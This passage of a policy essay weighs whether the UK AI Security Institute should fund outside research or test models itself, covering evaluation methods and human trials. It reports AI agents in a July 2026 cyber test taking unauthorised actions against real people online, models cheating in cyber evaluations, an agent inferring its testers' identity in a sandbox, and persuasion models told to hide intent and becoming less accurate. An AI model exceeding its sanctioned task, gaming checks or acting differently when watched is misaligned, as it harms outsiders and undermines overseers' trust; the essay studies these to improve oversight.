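A more immediate obstacle to certification, reported in ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector?*, is that few standards exist for an accredited firm to certify against. The government considered three ways to raise the quality of testing: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, it chose to begin with individuals and treat the other two as longer-term goals. Warner could fairly answer that the lack of standards is why the institute should write some, but it would first need to do measurement research to find out which tests work.

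Standards can also go out of date quickly. If the institute had turned its automated cyber evaluations into a national standard and stopped testing, it might never have developed expert probing, and accredited firms might still be certifying models with tests that often underestimate what the models can do. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, compared two bills in the US Congress and wanted the American institute to be able to attack and test models directly "instead of simply developing standards", because companies were unlikely to have the same expertise in-house.

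More testers also means more people with access to valuable unreleased models. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security of outside testing. Louise Marie Hurel, one of the researchers, said in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* that the risks, which include theft by state-sponsored hackers, "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls outside evaluators invaluable and proposes common rules for secure access. It doesn't conclude that governments should do all the testing. A state institute would be well suited to writing those rules, and could do so without giving up its own tests.

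### Paying others to do the research

In their Oxford memo, Thurnherr and colleagues assign one of three example evaluations to the state and set out how a government could build up the organisations that would do the rest. They imagine public bodies eventually concentrating on overseeing a private market in evaluations. If one institute does all the work, its mistakes and funding crises affect everyone. Competition could improve quality, and a variety of funders would protect the field if a government cut its institute's budget.

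The memo proposes a dozen measures. Some would make it easier to get started, such as free software and grants of money and computing power. A government could also help develop secure ways for outsiders to study a model in depth without copying it. Small organisations may worry about being sued over a test, so an institute could temporarily take on their legal liability. Accreditation would show buyers which evaluators to trust. Published guidelines would show evaluators which tests the government wants, although very specific ones could discourage them from trying anything else.

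The most useful suggestion may be that the institute act as a broker between evaluators and AI companies. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to please them, because it could lose its next contract over an unwelcome result. The institute could negotiate access on the evaluator's behalf and see the terms. Companies could also be required to tell the government in advance which safety tests they plan to run, which would make bad results harder to hide. The memo describes direct support, such as fast grants and liability cover, as help for the next two to four years that is unlikely to be sustainable for longer.

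Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* makes a similar case for the United States. It gives the example of a hospital executive who wants to buy an AI system to update health records and finds that the regulator's guidance amounts to telling hospitals to do a good job. An institute could not write a test for every such use, but it could release tools, publish guidance and perhaps pay for tests in particular industries. Although the essay strongly supports private evaluation, it also argues that the government should keep its own ability to test for catastrophic risks.

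The UK institute could apply the funding approach more strictly. It would stop building public benchmarks and cyber evaluations that need no secret information, and it would hand its studies of AI's social effects to universities. It would also give up most of its mitigation research, since alignment researchers can work on grants, and the institute already funds some of them. The remaining staff would handle classified work and decide whom to fund.

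A government that pays others gives up some control over quality, and economists have a well-known account of when that matters. In their 1997 paper *The Proper Scope of Government*, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked which services a government should buy from a contractor and which it should provide with its own employees. They assumed that no contract can describe everything the government cares about. The person running the service can put effort into two kinds of change that the contract doesn't cover:

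- *e* is effort spent on cutting costs. It saves *c*(*e*) but lowers the value of the service by *b*(*e*).
- *i* is effort spent on improving quality. It adds *β*(*i*) to the value of the service, after any extra expense.

The public would be best off if this person chose *e* and *i* to maximise

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone and keep the savings. To earn anything from better quality it has to renegotiate its price, and in the model it gets half of the gain. It therefore maximises

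*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The harm to quality, *b*(*e*), has dropped out, so the contractor cuts costs too much. A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change, so *b*(*e*) still counts. But once the employee has had a good idea, the government can carry out part of it without them. If *λ* is the share of the gain that needs their cooperation, the employee gets half of that share and maximises

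½*λ*[*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*)] − *e* − *i*

Since *λ* is at most 1, the employee never has more reason than the contractor to improve quality and usually has less. So a government should keep a service in-house when hidden cost-cutting would do serious damage and innovation matters little. It should contract out when it can specify or check quality, or when it badly needs innovation. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for public provision was very strong for the police and armed forces, and fairly persuasive for prisons, where a contractor can save money on guards. They saw a strong case for using private contractors for rubbish collection.

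An evaluation contract has features of both. Suppose the institute pays a firm a fixed £500,000 to find out whether a model can help with cyber attacks. The contract can specify the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the date of the report, but it can't easily specify how cleverly the testers must work to draw out the model's full ability. If they find nothing, the institute can't tell whether the model is weak or the testers gave up early. Say the firm can save £80,000 by replacing its best testers with a set of standard prompts, and that this makes the result worth £300,000 less to the public. Because its fee is fixed, the firm would keep the saving while the public bore the loss. An employee would need the institute's approval to make the same saving, and the institute would refuse.

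For a new method, however, the contractor has the stronger incentive. Suppose a better way of drawing out an AI model's ability would add £200,000 to the value of the test and take effort worth £70,000. The contractor would get half the gain, £100,000, and would develop the method, but an employee with *λ* = 0.5 would get only £50,000 and would not. The economic model probably overstates the weakness of employees' incentives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute attracts top technical staff on lower salaries than private firms offer, so money can't be their only reason for doing good work.

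By this test the institute should contract out whatever it can check afterwards, such as running a benchmark with known answers, writing software or recruiting volunteers for a trial. It should be much more careful about contracting out open-ended attempts to find dangerous abilities. It could make that work easier to check by including a model in which its own staff had already found a dangerous ability, to see whether the contractor finds it too, or by hiring two firms to test the same model separately. Both methods cost extra, and the first works only if the institute has staff who can find such abilities. The best argument against having the institute only fund research is that a funder with no active researchers will struggle to judge the work it has paid for.

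University grants carry less of this risk, because a professor can't keep the money saved by a careless experiment and has a reputation to protect. Judging by Aghion and colleagues' model of academic freedom, the greater danger is that the professor will do excellent work on a different question.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada chose a mixture of grants and state research. When it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, the government gave it C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British institute's annual budget. The government split the research between two existing organisations. CIFAR, a charity that supports networks of university researchers, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, which has its own government laboratories, does the work that ministers and officials direct. The Canadian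 institute also joined the funders of the British institute's alignment grants in 2025. This arrangement follows the economics fairly closely, with free exploration in universities and directed work in state laboratories. It also meant that Canada did not have to build a large new research body.

In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The centre had opened two years earlier with S$50 million from the country's digital regulator and its National Research Foundation. Practical testing tools come largely from outside the institute. The regulator set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that publishes free software for testing AI systems, including a toolkit for applications built on language models. The institute's academics can therefore work on long-term questions while the foundation maintains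 the tools that companies use.

Both arrangements are cheap and make good use of existing researchers, but neither country's institute tested Mythos before the British findings came out. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* attributes the British institute's close partnership with the US government to Britain's membership in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five countries. Canada is also a member, so membership alone can't explain why Anthropic gave the model to the British institute and not the Canadian one. The British institute's large in-house technical team probably helps explain it, since a company gains more from sharing a model with people who can find its flaws within a week.

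## Whether testing can be done without research

The UK institute could get methods for some parts of a test from somebody else, but other parts have no settled method. The people running the test have to invent one, often when a new model is about to go on sale. Critics who want the institute to concentrate on testing overlook this when they assume it could get its methods elsewhere.

### One evaluation, step by step

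Ministers might want to know whether a new model would let a criminal with little training break into a company's network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2024, describes how the institute's staff build such a test.

Testers need a *threat model*, an account of who might do the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. For example, a criminal may be unable to write the necessary software, or may get stuck after breaking into the first computer. A new AI model adds to the danger only if it removes such an obstacle. Police and security agencies have studied human attackers for decades, so testers can borrow much of the threat model from them. But testers can't look up which AI skills would make a criminal more dangerous. In 2024 AISI had only begun to map these routes to harm, and it warned that detailed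 work often needs very sensitive information about attackers.

Testers then have to turn the threat model into a set of tasks. Computer security already has a good format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player looks for data hidden on a target computer. An AI agent either finds the data or doesn't, so a program can mark the result. Testers still have to decide what the challenges should cover. AISI found that performance varied greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a weak result on one kind is poor evidence about the others. Some real tasks are too dangerous to set, so testers need a harmless substitute and evidence that it measures the same skill.

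Tests also need replacing as models improve. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against attack and built without deliberate vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and says Zero Energy was the most difficult network of this kind that AISI had built. Once a model has beaten the hardest test, its score shows only the minimum it can do, and testers need a harder test for the next model.

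Testers use a human baseline to interpret a score, and setting one is probably the most settled step in testing. Psychologists have long known how to recruit volunteers, pay them to try hard and check that they are paying attention. Testers mainly have to choose whom to recruit, how long to give them and whether to let them use the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory instructions. It grades cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. A scale like this stops working when models can do things that no available expert can.

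Elicitation is much less settled. Testers can reword their instructions, give the model software tools, train it further or get around its safeguards. They also keep the tasks they practise on separate from the ones they score, which is standard in machine learning. But they can't tell from any of this when they have reached the model's limit. AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be close.

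In 2026, AISI found that test results depend on *test-time compute*, the computing power an AI agent uses while it works on a task. Testers usually cap it, often by limiting the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the agent can process. Raising the cap changed models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. In a related study with the security firm Irregular, AISI found that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber security.

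A cap can hide progress. Suppose a test has five tasks, and a newer model can solve them all, using 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 million tokens respectively. An older model solves the two easiest tasks with the same number of tokens but never solves the others, however long it runs.

| Cap on each task | Older model's score | Newer model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 40% | 40% |
| 10 million tokens | 40% | 60% |
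| 50 million tokens | 40% | 100% |

Testers who used the lowest cap would report no progress. The right cap depends on what the criminal in the threat model would spend. If a million tokens cost $5, the hardest task would cost $250, which would deter few people planning to extort money from a company.

The cap can also affect what ministers tell Parliament. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), cited AISI tests showing that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were improving even faster. A different cap might have produced a different rate, and an institute that used whatever cap others had chosen could not have known this.

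Statistics is a mixture of old methods and new problems. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks ten times each and succeeds in half of the 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the testers want to know how the model would do on similar tasks, the 200 attempts are worth only

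*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *k* is the number of tasks, *m* is the number of attempts at each and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With *ρ* = 0.5 that comes to 200 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 36, and the margin of error grows to about 16 points. Survey statisticians worked this out long ago, for polls that interview several people in the same street.

AI testers face complications that pollsters don't, such as language models that grade the answers and make their own mistakes. AISI has published a method for checking these graders, and another for analysing results when tasks fall into groups. It has also released a tool that saves computing power by continuing a test where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is already precise.

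Better statistics can't fix a score that counts the wrong thing. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only whether the agent found the hidden data may record a success even if the agent cheated. Someone has to read the transcript, the record of everything the agent did, but there are far too many transcripts for people to read them all, so AISI has built software to search them.

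The least settled step is judging the danger from a test score. Ideally, testers would decide before the test which results would call for action. AISI had started work on such thresholds in 2024, but it thought the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify that a model was safe. It was still cautious in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it hoped to help establish good practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, similarly calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature".

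AISI also warned in October 2026 that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing its risks, especially because risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. Testing that starts once the model is finished comes too late for these risks. To catch them earlier, testers would have to learn how to study unfinished models inside the companies, and no standard test exists for that.

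Even deciding how thoroughly to test a model raises a research question. AISI planned three levels of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results would lead to one or two weeks of manual testing and then, if necessary, to several weeks of testing with outside experts and perhaps human volunteers. This approach saves a great deal of time, but it works only if the quick tests catch every model that needs the slower ones. AISI called whether they can do so an open scientific question, and an institute that tested many models with few staff would depend heavily on the answer.

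### What a tester can borrow

The best evidence that an institute could test without doing research is AISI's own software, Inspect, which it released in April 2024. Inspect does the repetitive work of an evaluation, such as sending a model its instructions, giving an agent tools and passing answers to another model for grading. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and DSIT calls it "an international reference point for AI evaluations".

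In June 2026 AISI published a guide to the rest of its testing system, along with much of the code. The system had taken two years to build. A researcher can use one piece of it, and a new institute can copy the whole design. A small country could therefore start testing models quickly without inventing much.

Testers using the software still have to choose the threat model and the cap on computing power, and borrowed tasks may be too easy by the time a new model arrives. A small institute can accept these limits if a larger one tests models first. The UK institute often has to test first, as it did with Mythos, so it cannot wait to see which tests work elsewhere. It could pay a university or a firm to develop methods in advance, but its staff would need to understand those methods well enough to change them within days when a model did something unexpected.

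### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. AI agents working on a cyber challenge had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. The most serious attempt failed because someone outside the institute became suspicious and refused to cooperate.

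AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, on an existing simulated network and a new one:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Agents took unauthorised action in 8% of runs overall, and in 21% of runs with Mythos 5. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because some agents used things an earlier agent had left online.

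Most of the causes AISI identified were in the design of the test. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as testers commonly did. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

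Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new products. It is hard to believe that an institute that admitted so many of its own mistakes would take part in a stunt.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It then resumed most of its testing, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

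A public body had removed a model's safety filters and connected it to the internet, and the people it targeted had never agreed to take part. If a British test damaged a hospital's computers in another country, the British government would have to answer for it. These could be reasons for a government not to run such tests at all, but moving the tests elsewhere would not remove the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents of their own that summer, and Narayan told Parliament about all of them together. A state institute at least answers to ministers, who can be made to explain its mistakes in public.

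The incident is a better argument for studying how to test. AISI described the evaluation as routine, but it relied on a judgement about internet access that had been reasonable for weaker models. An institute that only ran established tests and left the research to others would probably have been slower to notice that the judgement was outdated.

Still, some of the repairs needed no research. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so extending them to this one was ordinary engineering. An outside reviewer with the power to stop a dangerous test might have helped more than ten more scientists. AISI planned to have the non-profit METR review the incident, but a review after the event can't stop a test.

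AISI needed research to find a safer way of measuring the same behaviour. By 28 September it had built a simulation in which an agent could attempt an unauthorised attack without reaching real people. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In two months the institute had turned an accident into a test it could repeat on new models. It could not have borrowed that test from anyone whose methods still relied on the open internet.

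### Measuring AI without making it safer

People who want the institute to concentrate on testing can accept all of this and still oppose most of its research programme. National measurement laboratories, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory, study how to measure products without developing them. They can work out how to measure a battery's capacity, for example, without inventing a better battery. Similarly, the institute could keep its statisticians and test designers and leave research on alignment and safeguards to others.

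Governments have moved some way towards this view. When the American government's AI testing centre announced plans to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, it was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the country's measurement agency. The centre's director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The international network of AI safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

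The comparison is a good argument against much of the institute's mitigation research, because nobody needs to invent a new way of training models in order to test one. It works less well when a test depends on why a model behaves as it does, because a model, unlike a battery, may be able to tell that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported putting an AI agent in a sealed test environment to see what it could learn. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that knows this much might behave well only because it is being tested. To find out, testers have to study what the model is trying to do, which is also a central question in alignment research. AISI's investigation of why Mythos 5 misbehaved in July could count as testing or alignment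 research.

Testing a safeguard can also mean building one. In October 2026 AISI reported on removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. AISI found the method effective, but further training could undo it. Testing such a method before companies adopt it may require training a model that way. A measurement laboratory could reasonably do this, much as it builds its own instruments, without trying to develop the best safeguard on the market.

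The institute's record of finding flaws also fits the measurement view fairly well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, credit the institute with identifying "dozens of vulnerabilities" in frontier models before release. AISI gives a similar count for its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse. Finding these flaws takes people who are good at attacking models, but the companies can repair them without the institute's help, since they control the models and the filters around them.

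It is hard to judge the value of finding dozens of flaws without knowing how many the companies fixed, how serious they were and whether the companies would have found them anyway. Comparing flaws that the institute only reported with flaws for which it also suggested a repair would also help with the dispute over mitigation research. If the companies fixed the second group sooner, or those fixes held up better against new attacks, the institute would have a good reason to keep some people who know how to build safeguards. If the suggestions made no difference, it could leave repairs to the companies and have those people work on better tests.

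## Large trials with human participants

Researchers need volunteers to find out whether a model changes people's minds or helps a beginner in a laboratory, because testing the model alone can't show this. They need to assign some volunteers at random to use the model and others to do without it. Universities, non-profits and companies have run several good trials of this kind, and the institute has relied on outsiders for some of its own. Supporters of a state programme nevertheless count these trials among the things that only a government institute can or will do.

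### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether talking to an AI model makes people more likely to sign a petition. They compare the share who sign after talking to the model with the share who sign in a control group. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the share of people who typically sign and *d* is the difference the researchers hope to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. If about half the people sign, the formula becomes 3.92 / *d*².

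| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 392 |
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |

Detecting a difference one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people. Trials that measure opinions on a 100-point scale can use fewer people, because answers on a scale usually vary less than yes-or-no answers. If the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 2,450 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point difference. But comparing eight ways of persuading people takes that many for each, or 19,600 in all.

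### The persuasion experiments

The institute's best-known trial had to be large to make comparisons of this kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. The model tried to persuade them of a particular position, and participants rated their agreement before and after. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that this was the institute's first paper in the journal *Science*.

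The conversations shifted opinion by about 9 percentage points on average, an effect that a few hundred participants would have been enough to detect. The large sample let the researchers also find out what made a model persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving it personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, despite widespread fears about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model, using earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade people, and its effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

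The most persuasive methods tended to make models less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to persuade people by relying on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Very little of this work needed a government. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute, two of whom were also at Oxford, and the others came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. They recruited participants through Prolific, a commercial website open to anyone. The models were either open-weight or on sale, and part of the training could be done through the service OpenAI offers its customers for adapting models. The acknowledgements list national computing facilities and the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity. Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-author Helen Margetts had already published an experiment on whether larger models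 write more persuasive messages. University researchers would therefore probably have pursued the question anyway, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer people.

The trial measured opinions, but a smaller one has since measured actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 people the chance to sign a real petition after talking to a model. In two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue, among the best ways to change opinions, produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A ranking based on 77,000 people's opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do. Both trials also paid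 people to take part, and few voters may be willing to argue with a chatbot for several minutes unpaid.

### Novices in the laboratory

The institute has said much less about its trials in biology. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes people without a scientific background writing instructions for a laboratory procedure, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with the model would have.

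Carrying out laboratory instructions is harder than writing them. AISI's only stated findings on practical laboratory work are that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample size and no comparison with people who lacked a model. The heavier users might have succeeded more often because they were more determined. AISI said it hoped to publish more of this work later.

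Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a much better documented trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitated the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

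Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group got further on most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the AI group's estimated success rate was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely for those models and participants, but a smaller, useful benefit is still possible.

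The researchers chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Hardly anyone did, so the trial was too small. By the formula above, adjusted for rare successes, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 317 people in each group, around four times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues called their trial the largest of its kind.

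AI companies have run trials too, mostly using written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some without. OpenAI reported that people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model clearly helped participants in a trial with 33 biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though nobody produced a fully workable plan. A company can therefore publish a result that makes its product look dangerous, at least when it has already decided to restrict that product.

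### Novices attempting cyber attacks

For cyber attacks, the institute commissioned RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, to run a trial with 157 people at several levels of skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made no statistically significant difference in most comparisons. On the easiest attack, the success rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks.

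With about 78 people in each group, a trial can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 22 points, and the novices were only part of each group. An 18-point rise in successful attacks would worry any security agency, but this trial was too small to establish whether the rise was real. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the result as evidence that the models are safe.

### Emotional reliance

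The institute also studied what happens when people talk to a friendly AI model every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with a version of Llama, an open-weight model, every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people chatted with it only once. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to turn its friendliness up or down. At the friendliest setting it told jokes and claimed to have feelings, and at the least friendly it was cold and formal. Participants couldn't undo this by asking the model to change its tone, which often works when researchers control a model with written instructions.

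At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but after 20 sessions the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who used the friendly versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no measurable effect on their emotional health or social lives. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly model, which behaved much like models released in 2025.

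The model was much smaller than the best commercial ones, and most of the measures were self-reported. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to the four-week trial or the single chat, so comparisons between these groups are weaker than comparisons between levels of friendliness. In a separate trial by Luettgau and colleagues, summarised in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI model's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

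OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a similar four-week trial, published in 2025. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem for their main question by randomly assigning how friendly each participant's chatbot was. The institute's trial was about twice the size and better designed to find out how a chatbot's friendliness affects people, though OpenAI and MIT tested the product that people actually use.

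### The trials side by side

| Trial | Sponsor or organiser | People | Length | Models | Safeguards off? | Null result published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Institute and four universities | 76,977 | About 9 minutes of conversation | 19, open-weight and commercial | Not needed | Yes, for one training method |
| Emotional reliance (Kirk and colleagues) | Institute and Oxford | 2,028, plus 1,506 with one chat | 4 weeks | Llama, altered | Not needed | Yes, on wellbeing |
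| Laboratory work (AISI) | Institute | Not given | Not given | Not named | Not given | No |
| Cyber attacks (Aguirre and colleagues) | Institute, through RAND | 157 | September 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | No | Yes |
| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Industry body and charities | 153 | 8 weeks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes |
| Biological threats on paper | OpenAI | 100 | One session | GPT-4 | Yes, for experts | Yes |
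| Emotional use | OpenAI and MIT | 981 | 4 weeks | ChatGPT | No | Yes, mixed results |

### Money and staff

Online trials are cheap for a government institute. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people about £12 an hour in the petition experiments. At that rate, if each session took 15 minutes, the persuasion trial's 77,000 participants would cost £231,000 before Prolific's fees, compared with the institute's spending of around £66 million a year. A university team could raise £231,000 from an ordinary research grant, so the trial is weak evidence that only a state can afford such work.

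Laboratory trials cost far more per person. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to one of its designers, writing for METR (2026). That was still less than the $2.9 million spent on a leading set of biology test questions. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, which is the AI developers' trade body, and from two charities, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Through the Forum, AI companies in effect shared the cost of research that Arrow would have expected each of them to neglect. However, this is only one trial, and grant funding can end after one.

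The designer thought skilled organisers were harder to find than money. Four people had worked on the trial for over a year, piloting tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting volunteers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that few standard ways to measure how AI affects human performance exist, so each team has to devise its own and check that they work. A permanent team could reuse what it learned. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, because AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. It says AI safety institutes could run these trials.

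A state institute is well suited to fund such a series, because it can promise steady funding and doesn't need each trial to produce an exciting paper. It is less obvious that its own staff should organise the volunteers. In their Oxford memo, Thurnherr and colleagues would leave uplift studies to third parties, and Active Site and RAND have shown that outsiders can run them.

### Ethical review

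A government has no special advantage in approving experiments on people. Universities have ethics committees, and private organisations can hire a review board. Active Site used one called Advarra. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which reports a trial run through Google's health app, also used Advarra. The persuasion trial had approval from the institute's own board, but it also had approval from committees at Oxford and MIT.

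The petition experiments show why the outside committees are useful. Hackenburg and colleagues report approval only from the institute's own Research Assurance Board, although four of the five authors also had university posts. The researchers told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade people. Participants consented to take part and learned the purpose afterwards, but by then some had signed political petitions with their real names. One petition called for a change in government policy to let asylum seekers work. A minister might struggle to explain why a government body was using AI to collect signatures on either side of that question. A university could run the same experiment with much less awkwardness.

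The risks are different in a laboratory, where a trial might teach someone a dangerous skill. Active Site dealt with this by using harmless materials and by having an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts consider the risks of publication. The British state has many such experts, but a small private organisation can evidently get their advice too.

### Access to models without safeguards

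A trial that tests how much a model could help a criminal may have to use a version of the model without safeguards. Otherwise, when participants fail, the researchers can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or refused to help. A government institute with close ties to AI companies seems to have an advantage in getting access to such a version.

Active Site, rather than the institute, ran the best trial so far. Its participants used models from three rival companies without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the trial the institute commissioned from RAND, half the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. RAND may have wanted realistic conditions, since an ordinary criminal would face refusals too. But a skilled attacker might get past them, and a later weakness in the safeguards could expose model abilities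 that the trial didn't measure.

Active Site's access depended on the goodwill of companies whose trade body was helping to pay for the trial. Staff from several of these companies also helped design it. A government institute might get the same access without taking the companies' money, though it too would depend on their goodwill. The persuasion and reliance trials hardly depended on it, because the researchers could buy the models or alter open-weight ones.

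### Freedom to publish unwelcome results

Several of these organisations have published null results, but whether a null result is unwelcome depends on who funded the work. Active Site's finding surprised experts, and it was fairly good news for the companies that had funded the trial through their trade body. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design, though two of the funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers had registered their main measure and analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, which made the result hard to hide or misrepresent. A large benefit from AI would have tested the arrangement better, because the companies might have disliked that result and the biosecurity experts might have had honest reasons to withhold it.

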